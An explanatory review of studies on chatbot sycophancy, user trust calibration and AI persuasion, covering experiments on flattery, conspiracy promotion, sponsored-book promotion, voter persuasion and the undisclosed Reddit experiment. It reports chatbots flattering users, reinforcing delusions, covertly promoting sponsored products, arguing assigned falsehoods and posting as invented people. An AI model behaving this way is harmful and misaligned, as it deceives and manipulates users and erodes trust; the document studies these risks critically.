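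| | Adopted the user's view | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral in tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreement made the model seem more authentic when its tone was neutral, but less authentic when it came with praise. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal as sincere but start to suspect a motive when several arrive together. For example, a car buyer might accept a seller's compliment, or the seller's agreement that the price is high, but suspect a sales tactic if the seller does both in every sentence.

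The effect on trust is less certain than the effect on authenticity. Sun and Wang estimated it indirectly, by linking the versions to authenticity and authenticity to trust. In the same data, praise made the model feel more like a social partner, which was linked to higher trust, and agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. These effects oppose each other, so the combination of praise and agreement may not have lowered trust overall. The difference in authenticity was only just statistically significant (P = 0.033), with an average of 56 people per group.

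Participants hardly noticed the praise. They scored the praising versions at 4.97 for being complimentary, encouraging and polite, compared with 4.81 for the neutral ones. A model that flattered as heavily as the withdrawn GPT-4o might make users more suspicious. Users are least likely to question agreement when its tone is sober, and many of the replies collected by Cheng and colleagues read that way.

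### Trust after being contradicted

The experiments in which chatbots promoted or debunked conspiracy theories also measured trust. The January 2026 version of that work, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, reports how participants in the first experiment rated the two chatbots.

| Measure | Promoting | Debunking |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.82 | 0.41 |
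| Biased rather than unbiased (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Rise in trust in generative AI (1 to 7 scale) | 0.51 | 0.37 |

The promoting chatbot seemed more collaborative to participants, probably because they had chosen theories they found partly credible. It could build on that suspicion, which the debunking chatbot had to argue against. But participants rated the two chatbots about equally biased, with a difference of 0.05 points that is well within chance. The second experiment, with the standard version of GPT-4o, showed the same pattern.

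Trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation. The rise after debunking was nearly three quarters as large as the rise after promotion, so agreement helps trust but isn't required for it. Some of the increase may have come from people being impressed by a quick, knowledgeable reply on a subject they chose, whatever the AI argued, but the experiment had no control group to measure this.

These participants saw the chatbot that contradicted them as no more biased than the one that agreed, whereas Rathje's participants saw disagreeable chatbots as highly biased. The difference most likely depends on how committed people were to their views. Someone who rates a theory at 55 out of 100 has little to defend, while someone who has held a view on abortion for twenty years may take an objection as a sign that the chatbot is biased toward the other side. The conspiracy experiments also measured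 trust in generative AI in general, while most of the others measured trust in the particular chatbot.

### What a "yes" is worth

Trusting an adviser who agrees is often reasonable, because a suspicion is more likely to be true if someone who is usually right confirms it. Drawing that conclusion is a mistake when the adviser would have agreed anyway, and a short calculation shows how large the error can be.

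Suppose a resident thinks it equally likely that the bus lanes have or have not slowed down ambulances. She asks an adviser who says "true" 80 percent of the time when a claim is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. After hearing "true", the probability she should give the claim is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8

If 50 of 100 such claims are true, this adviser would say "true" to 40 of the true ones and 10 of the false ones. Of those 50 "true" answers, 40 would be correct, so hearing "true" should raise her belief from 50 to 80 percent.

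An adviser who always agrees would say "true" to all 100. Only half of those answers would be correct, so her belief should stay at 50 percent. She can't tell from a single answer which adviser she is talking to, because both use the same word.

If she mistakes the second adviser for the first, each "true" multiplies her odds by four (0.8 ÷ 0.2). Starting from even odds, three answers raise them to 4 to 1, then 16 to 1, then 64 to 1. Her belief rises from 50 percent to 80, then 94, then 98, although she has learned nothing about ambulances. This assumes she treats the three answers as independent checks, for example because she asks about the claim from three different angles. Many people would be more cautious when the same source repeats itself.

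Real models fall between these extremes. A model that behaves like the first adviser half the time and agrees with her the other half would say "true" to 90 percent of her correct suspicions and 60 percent of her incorrect ones. One "true" should raise her belief only to 60 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.5). If the model says "false", her belief should fall to 20 percent, exactly as it would with the first adviser, because the model disagrees only when it is actually assessing the claim. Users of a sycophantic model should therefore give its disagreement more weight than its agreement. The experiments on trust suggest that many people tend to give agreement more weight instead.

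Users can partly check a chatbot's answer by asking the question both ways. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, for example, a chatbot is likely to say yes whether it is asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If it says yes to both, its answers are not evidence about the length of films.

Users can make the same mistake when a chatbot gives reasons as well as a verdict. If it looks for facts that support whatever the user already thinks, those facts may all be true and still be weak evidence of which side is right, because a user with the opposite view would have received facts supporting that view. Someone who treats such a list as a fair sample will become too confident, which may have happened to the people who received one-sided facts in Rathje's third experiment.

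### Reports of reinforced delusions

The most alarming accounts of sycophancy concern people who lost touch with reality while using a chatbot. Futurism's *Extremely Subjective Reality* describes a man who had a mental breakdown while ChatGPT reinforced his one-sided view of his relationship, and who physically abused and harassed his former fiancée. It also describes a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT supported his paranoid beliefs. OpenAI and Google face lawsuits claiming that heavy use of sycophantic chatbots led to financial ruin, psychological harm and deaths.

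These are case reports and legal claims, not experiments. They give good reason to investigate, and transcripts can show that a chatbot endorsed a delusion, but not what would have happened without the chatbot, because people developed delusions long before chatbots existed and could find support for them elsewhere.

United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model of how the process might work. It simulates an ideal reasoner who updates beliefs perfectly in response to evidence. The reasoner suggests a hunch and the AI affirms it. The reasoner grows more confident and suggests a bolder version, which the AI also affirms. Even this reasoner could end up with a false belief. The model shows that the process doesn't depend on gullibility, but not how often it happens to real people.

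The experiments with real people deal with much milder effects. Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose everyday conflicts that would cause little distress, and Rathje's participants discussed politics. Becoming more certain about gun control is not a mild form of delusion, and may have quite different causes from a psychotic episode. Kirgis and colleagues did test delusions, but with a simulated user, so their results can't show what happens to people. So many people use chatbots that some would, by coincidence alone, become psychotic during a period of heavy use. To estimate the added risk, researchers would need to compare how often psychosis begins among heavy users and among similar people who rarely use chatbots, and to allow for the possibility that people who are becoming ill start using them more.

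## Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

Someone who trusts a chatbot too much might trust it less after seeing its mistakes. Experiments that measure a single conversation can't show whether this happens, so they may understate or overstate how persuasive a familiar chatbot is.

Calibrated trust is reliance that rises and falls with how often the adviser is right. The most discussed failure is overreliance, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as relying on a model more than its abilities warrant, for example by accepting a wrong answer. People can also ignore a good adviser. Jones and colleagues ran four preregistered experiments to test how well people calibrate their trust.

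### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone drops a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. It falls, because the rock displaces its own weight in water while it is in the canoe, but only its own volume once it sinks. Students in the first two experiments got 49 percent of the questions right, about the same as guessing.

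Each participant then discussed five of the questions, for up to five minutes per question, with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was usually GPT-4.5, which the researchers told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Depending on the group, the adviser argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, in half of them or in none. In the fifth, the adviser always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched.

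| Share who adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: feedback, participants unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Second experiment: no feedback, participants unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Third experiment: feedback, participants sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Third experiment: no feedback, participants sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

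When participants got feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record. The adviser's record made no clear difference when they got no feedback.

The third experiment is the strongest evidence because it assigned feedback at random, while the first two used separately recruited groups. It also set the AI a harder task. The fifth question was the one each participant had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 percent, so the AI was always arguing for a falsehood. The 67 percent figure is therefore less reassuring than it first looks. Two thirds of the people whose AI had been right four times in a row accepted its wrong answer, even though their trust matched its record.

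The 10-point difference without feedback, which seems to favour the unhelpful model, could easily be due to chance. These two groups had only 97 people in total, so the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way. A good record could still have helped by as much as 10 points, but it is very unlikely to have helped by anything near the 46 points seen with feedback.

### Trust that starts high

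Participants mostly followed the AI from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary at first and to trust it more as it proved reliable. The researchers conclude that people start with high trust in these models and lose it only when they see evidence of error.

A good record would add little to trust that is already high. Suppose someone starts out trusting a chatbot as if they had seen it get 8 answers out of 10 right. Four more right answers would raise that record to 12 out of 14, or 86 percent, while four wrong answers would lower it to 8 out of 14, or 57 percent. Trust rises by 6 points in one case and falls by 23 in the other, although the person gives every answer equal weight. The calculation also makes it less surprising that 61 percent of unsure participants followed an adviser that had just been wrong four times, even though they rated its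 reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Without feedback on whether the answers were right, the person's trust would stay where it started.

The third experiment fits this account less well. Feedback lowered the share who followed the unhelpful model by 27 points, but it also raised the share who followed the helpful one by 29. Perhaps people do gain trust in a model when their trust has room to rise. Or they may have lost trust in themselves. The researchers had chosen questions so that two of each participant's first four confident answers were wrong, and only those who received feedback found this out. People who have just learned that half of their confident answers were wrong have good reason to listen to an adviser, particularly one that was right each time.

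In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the AI disagreed with participants who received no feedback, it changed their minds 81 percent of the time if it was right and 48 percent if it was wrong. But those who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. They apparently rejected particular answers without concluding that the AI was unreliable. In the first experiment, even people who saw that it was often wrong couldn't tell why, and thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception about equally likely.

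The results of the quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* are somewhat more hopeful. Claude's lead over human persuaders shrank from about 13 points on the first question to roughly 4 on the tenth, and its persuasiveness clearly declined only when it argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it. They later followed its advice 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for others.

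Holding out against a human persuader made almost no difference to how often people followed that person later. This suggests that people who held out against Claude learned something about it and weren't simply harder to persuade. Quiz takers could also often check Claude against what they knew, since those working alone got 70 percent of their questions right, whereas the students puzzling over the canoe mostly could not.

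### The same test with human advisers

In the fourth experiment, 263 American adults recruited through Prolific took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. Everyone received feedback, and the adviser had been right in all or half of the earlier conversations. Across all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with the human 65 percent.

Those two figures include conversations in which the adviser supported the answer the person had already given, so they don't measure how often advisers changed people's minds. When the adviser disagreed in the first conversation, the AI persuaded the person 83 percent of the time and the human 50 percent. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge of the questions, so the AI faced much weaker competition here than in the comparisons with debaters and canvassers.

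A good record made more difference for AI advisers than for human ones. In the fifth conversation, 90 percent of people followed an AI that had always been right, and 55 percent followed one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People may expect a machine to be more consistent than a person, and so infer more from its past answers. Another explanation, which seems at least as likely, is that the human advisers often defended correct answers badly. When arguing for the truth, they made false statements in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. One claimed that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Feedback would show that such an adviser had picked the right answer, but the explanation gave little reason to trust them on the next question.

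This experiment also tested, as planned, whether trust grows. It compared the success rate in the first conversation, 83 percent for both groups of AI advisers combined, with the rate in the last, 90 percent for the always-right AI. The difference could be due to chance. The comparison was also biased against finding a rise, because most of the AI's first answers were true but only half of its last ones were. A fairer comparison, which the researchers chose afterwards, showed a rise from 74 to 90 percent that was only just statistically significant.

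### Flattery and truth

GPT-5.5 labelled the tactics used in all 3,563 conversations. Of the tactics it looked for, flattery had the strongest link with success. After accounting for the other tactics, the odds of persuading someone who disagreed were 83 percent higher when the AI flattered them. When the flattery came in the AI's first message, the odds were about two and a half times as high.

Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, and they do not claim that it caused the success. A model may compliment people who already seem to be changing their minds. Flattery may help persuade people, but it evidently isn't necessary. On the same questions, the newer GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8 percent of conversations, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5.

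People could learn whom to trust without being told the answers if true claims were much easier to defend than false ones, but the advantage of arguing for the truth was limited. Across the conversations where the AI's record could not distort the comparison, it succeeded 81 percent of the time when arguing for the truth and 71 percent when arguing for a falsehood. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point among people who were 50 percent confident in their own answer and 17 points among those 90 percent confident.

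Confidence therefore partly protects people who happen to be right. But participants were at least 90 percent confident in only about a fifth of their initial answers, and 45 percent of those answers were wrong. People who rated themselves as experts in a subject were no harder to persuade than others, and people who enjoy effortful thinking were only slightly harder to persuade.

When the AI displayed an answer without discussing it, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. Conversation seems to give people a chance to find the flaws in a false argument. Sometimes the model identified them first. It abandoned its assigned position in 8 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend a falsehood, and in only 1 of the 1,467 in which it had to defend the truth.

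### When the answer never arrives

These experiments were more like a physics lesson than ordinary life. The no-feedback results all come from psychology students at one American university, who were about 21 on average and earned nothing extra for correct answers. Each student used the adviser for a few minutes in a single session and could not look anything up. Few real chatbots are wrong every time, and someone with money at stake might check more carefully.

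*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with other sources or ask the chatbot to explain itself. It is less clear that they do. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes a study of people researching products, in which those using a chatbot-style search tool tended to accept its first answer, even on difficult tasks where its accuracy was low.

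People probably find it harder to learn when to trust a chatbot in politics than in the laboratory. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad recipe finds out by dinner time. If a chatbot says that new bus lanes will shorten journeys, the evidence may take two years to arrive. By then, fuel prices and roadworks will also have changed the traffic, and few people will remember what the chatbot said. Measurements also can't settle whether the council should give buses priority over cars, because that is partly a question of values.

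Conspiracy theories are also harder to correct because believers may distrust the source of the correction. Participants in the experiments had no reason to doubt the source of their feedback. But someone who thinks the government planned the attacks of 11 September won't accept an official inquiry as the correct account, and may count its findings as further evidence of the plot. The researchers who corrected participants straight after a chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory had an authority that few people have outside a study.

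When people don't find out who was right, they may judge an adviser by whether it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung, in which people without feedback came to trust advisers who confidently shared their view. Agreement is a reasonable guide if the person is usually right and the adviser thinks independently, but a sycophantic chatbot doesn't think independently. Jones and colleagues removed this cue by having the adviser agree in exactly half of the first four conversations. In everyday use, where the cue remains, trust may drift towards whichever chatbot agrees most.

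### Weeks instead of minutes

Longer studies have mostly measured attachment to a chatbot, and few record whether its advice was good. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) found that students who used ChatGPT more often trusted it more, which may be because successful use built their trust or because trust led them to use it more. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI over time although they recognised its imperfections. Their trust may not have been misplaced, since a tool with known faults can still be worth using.

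*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of these studies. It reports a four-week randomised trial that used five versions of an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, made by adjusting its internal activity. The versions ran from cold and formal to very warm, and the warm ones joked, expressed emotions, and behaved as if they wanted a relationship with the user. Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either personal matters or public policy.

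At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an older three-week study in which people's attraction to a chatbot also fell over time. In the newer trial, however, people became sadder about ending their conversations as the weeks passed, especially with the warm versions. Much of this increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

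Warmth also affected reliance, which the researchers measured by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the AI, acted on its advice, or used its information. Reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions, although people rated them as no more helpful than the cold ones. The effect is small, but it suggests that people did not match their reliance to how useful the AI was. The difference between topics was larger. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters relied on the AI 7.2 points more than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the gap was 10.1 points. Some of that gap is to be expected, because a conversation about a quarrel with a sister is more likely than a debate about tax to produce advice that people can act on.

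Kirk and colleagues did not vary how accurate the AI was, so the trial can't show whether attached users would overlook bad advice. Two other longitudinal studies can't show this either. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who trusted a chatbot more were also more emotionally dependent on it, but it measured trust only at the end of the study, so either could have come first. In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025), attachment rose more among active users than among a comparison group, but self-reported dependence did not rise significantly.

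In the four-week trial, repeated use did change one belief. Afterwards, belief that AI systems are conscious and have feelings was 4.9 points higher among people who had talked to the warm versions than among those who had talked to the cold ones. In a separate group that had only one conversation, the difference a month later was 0.9 points and could be due to chance. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious. The warm versions had also spent four weeks talking as if they had emotions and experiences, so participants could take the AI's own behavior as evidence, which they couldn't do with a chatbot arguing about housing.

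## When persuasion becomes manipulation, and how large the risk is

People who rarely find out whether a chatbot was right have to rely on its honesty. The harm a persuasive chatbot can do therefore depends on how it persuades as well as on how many people it reaches.

Rational persuasion means giving people reasons and leaving them to judge whether the reasons are good. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement. A doctor who shows a patient the survival rates for two operations is using rational persuasion. If the doctor exaggerates the danger of one operation because the other pays better, that is manipulation, even if the better-paid operation is the right choice.

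### Three test cases

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that it will argue against their conspiracy theory, then presents true and relevant evidence. This is rational persuasion, because the user knows the chatbot's aim and can argue back or leave. The chatbot doesn't seem to need to hide its aim to be persuasive, since announcing the aim made no clear difference in *Just the Facts*.

If a long list of claims persuades partly by its length, that part of the effect bypasses the reader's judgement, even if every claim is true. A transcript alone therefore can't always show whether a chatbot manipulated someone.

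A chatbot that uses only true facts but chooses which ones to present is harder to classify, because every advocate selects facts. A defence lawyer leaves out the prosecution's best points, but the jury expects this and also hears from the prosecution. A chatbot that says it works for the campaign against the bus lanes is in much the same position. Selection becomes manipulation when the chatbot poses as a neutral source, or when it picks facts to make someone believe what the people behind it know to be false. The chemtrails argument built from true statements would be manipulation for the second reason.

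The third case is a friendly assistant whose maker takes money to favour a product. A user who asks which product is best assumes the assistant is trying to answer that question. This is manipulation even if everything the assistant writes about the product is accurate, because the user has a false impression of whom it works for. Researchers have measured how well this manipulation works.

### An assistant paid to sell books

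*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* reports two preregistered experiments with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

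| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

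Participants who noticed promotion identified the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no promotion scored zero. Most people scored zero, and only 22.3 percent of those who talked to the chatbot that promoted books without a label noticed any bias. Those who did usually named the right books.

The chatbots rarely lied to promote sponsored books. Outright inventions were only 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in those of other books. Instead, the models praised the sponsored books and played down the alternatives. Caveats and warnings were 55 points more common for books without a sponsor, and flat, perfunctory descriptions were 42 points more common. These two tactics were the most strongly associated with choosing a sponsored book, but that doesn't prove they caused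 the choices, because the tactics were left up to the models. The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the difference in enthusiasm didn't reflect the books' merits. A reader who saw one lukewarm sentence about a novel could not know that the same model would have praised it if it had been sponsored.

The share of users who chose a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with the warning and labels, but the difference could be due to chance. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 7 points, so the warning and labels might have reduced the share by as much as 12 points or not at all. The labelled and unlabelled versions also ran in separate experiments, a few weeks apart. Labelling makes the assistant more honest, but users can't tell from the labels that it is disparaging the other books.

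Hiding the promotion made it less effective, apparently because the models had to tone it down. A seller would therefore have to choose between a more persuasive chatbot and one whose promotion users are less likely to notice.

One practical test of manipulation is whether people would have decided differently if they had known how someone was influencing them. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and about a third kept the book. The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 points with each of the three promoting chatbots. It fell by 1.2 points on the search page, a drop that could be chance. Some people therefore objected to the influence once they understood it, but most who had kept their book still wanted it.

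Few people have strong feelings about which of several thousand books to read next, and a poor choice does them little harm, so the same tactics might be much less effective for a car or a pension. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and the tactics might work better for a real advertiser, who would pay to promote books to the people most likely to enjoy them.

### Voters in three countries

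Presidential candidates are a harder test of AI persuasion because most voters already have an opinion of them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested AI models that argued for one of the two main candidates in each of three national elections. Participants rated their preference from 0 to 100 before and after the chat. They knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the experiment did not depend on hiding that aim.

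| Election | Participants | Shift among voters who favoured the other candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026) reports that the model supporting Trump moved his opponents by 1.51 points, while Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads* reports 2.3. Both figures are smaller than the shift that the model supporting Harris produced among her opponents.

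Americans may have changed their views least because they had the firmest opinions. Trump was running for the third time, while the Canadian Liberal leader, Mark Carney, had led his party for less than two months. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the results for a state ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Few voters can have thought much about that question, and *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports effects of 10 points or more on it.

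The models relied on factual claims here too. When Lin and colleagues stopped them from citing facts, the effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78 percent in Poland. Most of the claims were accurate, but models supporting right-leaning candidates made more false ones in all three countries, despite instructions to stick to facts. False claims can mislead voters even when there is no intent to deceive. Waldron quotes David Rand, a senior author of the study, as saying that arguments from accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

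The American effects were about four times as large as those of television-style adverts in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Rand told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", but substantially bigger than one would expect from adverts. However, this compares Lin's results with earlier studies of different people in different years. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots and adverts directly in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They randomly assigned people to talk to Claude 3.7 Sonnet or watch a campaign advert of 30 to 60 seconds on the same policy. Averaged over three issues, the chatbot was almost exactly as persuasive as the advert.

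That comparison is fairer, though it concerned policies rather than candidates. An advert also takes far less of a voter's time than a conversation, so a campaign that can get only limited attention from voters might do better to show them several adverts, even if one conversation persuaded people more than one advert.

### Signing a real petition

The ultimate aim of a campaign is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* tested whether AI can do this, using ten petitions by real British organisations on subjects including nuclear weapons, child poverty and the treatment of pigs. Models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 talked to participants for about seven minutes, while a control group chatted about something neutral. The researchers counted participants who agreed to sign only if they then entered their name and email address on a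 separate website and accepted updates from the organisation.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, with 8,000 people, and by 19.7 points in the second, with 9,950. In the first experiment, the share of a cash bonus that people gave to the organisation behind the petition also rose by 4.9 percentage points.

The researchers then checked whether the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures, and found no sign that they did. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Both estimates are imprecise because they are based on so few data points. With eight strategies, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

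Comparing the strategies gives better evidence. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures, raising signing by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a version that could combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Versions that people said taught them more also changed attitudes more, but they did not produce more signatures.

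One reason may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who already supported it. A persuasive chatbot can therefore help a campaign by getting supporters to act, even if it changes no one's mind, and experiments that measure only opinions would not detect this.

The researchers told the models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. A real campaign that did this would be hiding the chatbot's purpose from people who thought they were having an ordinary chat, which is at least mildly manipulative even if everything the chatbot wrote was true. It is unclear how many participants would have signed if they had known. Signing was also free and took only a minute, so the results are weak evidence of whether a chatbot could persuade someone to vote, change their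 diet or get vaccinated.

### From one conversation to a whole population

A persuasive chatbot can change how a population acts only if several steps succeed. Someone has to reach people with it, and they have to be willing to talk to it. The conversation then has to change their minds or their plans, and the change has to last until they act. If only a few people get through one step, the later steps can affect only those few.

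In the simplest version, the average change among everyone contacted is

share who finish a conversation × shift that remains

In the contests with human persuaders, the AI's effect on policy attitudes after about ten months was 1.9 points on a 100-point scale. Suppose a campaign contacts people about a policy, and those who finish a conversation keep a shift of that size. If 2 percent finish, the average shift among everyone contacted is 0.02 × 1.9, or 0.038 points. If 30 percent finish, it is 0.57 points.

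Willingness to talk makes a fifteenfold difference here. If only 2 percent took part, matching that gain through persuasion alone would require a lasting shift of 28.5 points per conversation, more than twice what the AI achieved immediately after the conversation. Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, makes a similar argument about online content in general. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

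According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, about half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and about a third in the United States, so timing matters too. A campaign would not normally wait ten months for its result. If it held the conversations in the last days before a vote, when nearly all of the 12.9-point effect might remain, the average effect at 2 percent participation would be about 0.26 points.

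A small average effect can still matter in a close election. Rand said about one in 25 American participants reported a change in how they intended to vote, and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. If 20,000 of the million people contacted finished a conversation, the American rate would mean 800 changed intentions. That is a generous estimate of the votes gained, because it assumes every change favoured the campaign and lasted until polling day. A rival with a similar chatbot could also win some of those voters back.

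Repeated conversations could make the effect larger. Suppose someone has one conversation a month, each moves them 8 points, and half of the accumulated shift fades before the next. The shift just after each conversation would be 8 points, then 12, then 14, approaching 16. But this assumes the tenth conversation persuades as well as the first, and the chatbot may have run out of new arguments by then. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Those who distrusted scientific authority found the messages increasingly tiring and became less likely to support climate action, while those who trusted it became more supportive. Nobody has yet shown whether the effects of repeated AI conversations accumulate or whether people tire of them.

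Campaigns may not need conversations. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither tailoring a message to the reader nor interacting with them was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. The larger British experiments did find an advantage for conversation, but a modest advantage might not make up for losing everyone who would read a message but doesn't want to chat.

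### The Reddit experiment and other real uses

Participants in the best-known test outside a paid survey did not know they were taking part. In April 2025, the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, revealed that researchers from the University of Zurich had run AI accounts there for several months, posting well over a thousand comments. Some accounts posed as invented people, including a rape survivor and a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, a model first guessed the user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

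Users of the forum can mark a comment that changed their view. The researchers' draft reported that the AI comments earned this mark at three to six times the human rate. The draft never went through peer review, because the researchers decided not to publish it after the protests. They also compared the AI with whoever happened to comment on the forum, which is a much weaker test than comparing it with trained debaters. And someone who marks a comment may be conceding one point without giving up their opinion.

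The moderators objected that nobody had agreed to take part and that the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. Reddit said it was considering legal action. The researchers replied that the danger was important enough to justify the study, that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic, and that they had read every comment before it was posted. Their point about realism is fair, since reliance on paid survey volunteers is one of the main weaknesses of research in this field. But they could have hidden that an AI was writing without inventing a rape survivor. A false life story is deception by any definition, and readers had good reason to give a survivor's testimony more weight than an anonymous argument.

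Campaigns and covert influence operations have reportedly begun to use AI to hold text conversations as well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an NPR report on political text messages, a case study that the company Convos published about a Wisconsin Supreme Court election, and a report by Anthropic on the misuse of its models, all from 2026. These sources are evidence that AI is being used this way, but not that it wins votes. A company has an interest in presenting its own work as a success, and a developer that catches an operation using its model can't normally see whether the targets changed their minds. To measure the effect, a campaign would have to leave out some voters at random and compare them afterwards with the voters it contacted.

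Election results don't isolate the effect either. *Synthetic political actors* lists candidacies built around AI, such as AI Steve, which came last of eight with 179 votes. A digital-democracy project that began with a candidacy for governor of Tokyo grew into a party that won 11 seats in Japan's House of Representatives in 2026. But voters may have liked the party's policies or its human candidates, so its success is weak evidence about AI persuasion, as is AI Steve's failure.

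### Concentrated influence or small effects

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate influence. Governments, companies and rich campaigns may get the best systems first and use them in place of professional persuaders. Alternatively, everyone may get the same systems, and power may pass to the developers, who decide which positions a model will argue for. This second possibility is easy to overlook because access would appear equal. The conspiracy experiments give a small example of it. Three companies' models usually promoted a theory when told to, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it.

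Cheap persuasion could also spread influence more widely. A residents' group campaigning about bus lanes could use a chatbot, as could a local charity that can't afford canvassers. Developers' control is also limited, because anyone can run an open model and, as the 2025 experiments showed, make it more persuasive.

AI persuasion may have only small effects because people ignore most political messages, and those who do pay attention usually have opinions already. Political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point, according to the estimate Vargiu and Nai consider realistic. AI does not obviously overcome inattention or existing opinions, and it may also have trouble getting past the identity checks on platforms and messaging services. Hackenburg and colleagues raise all of these points themselves. They are less confident that people will dismiss messages they know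 an AI wrote, since labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive.

These arguments apply best to a campaign that sends its chatbot to strangers, and less well to an assistant that people already use every day. Whoever controls that assistant has the access and attention that a campaign would struggle to buy, so even a slight slant in its answers could reach far more people than a highly persuasive campaign bot. None of this evidence shows that anyone has slanted a major assistant's political answers to win votes. Commercial influence is a more immediate risk, because companies are already experimenting with sponsored content in chatbots, and the book experiment suggests that most users would not notice it.

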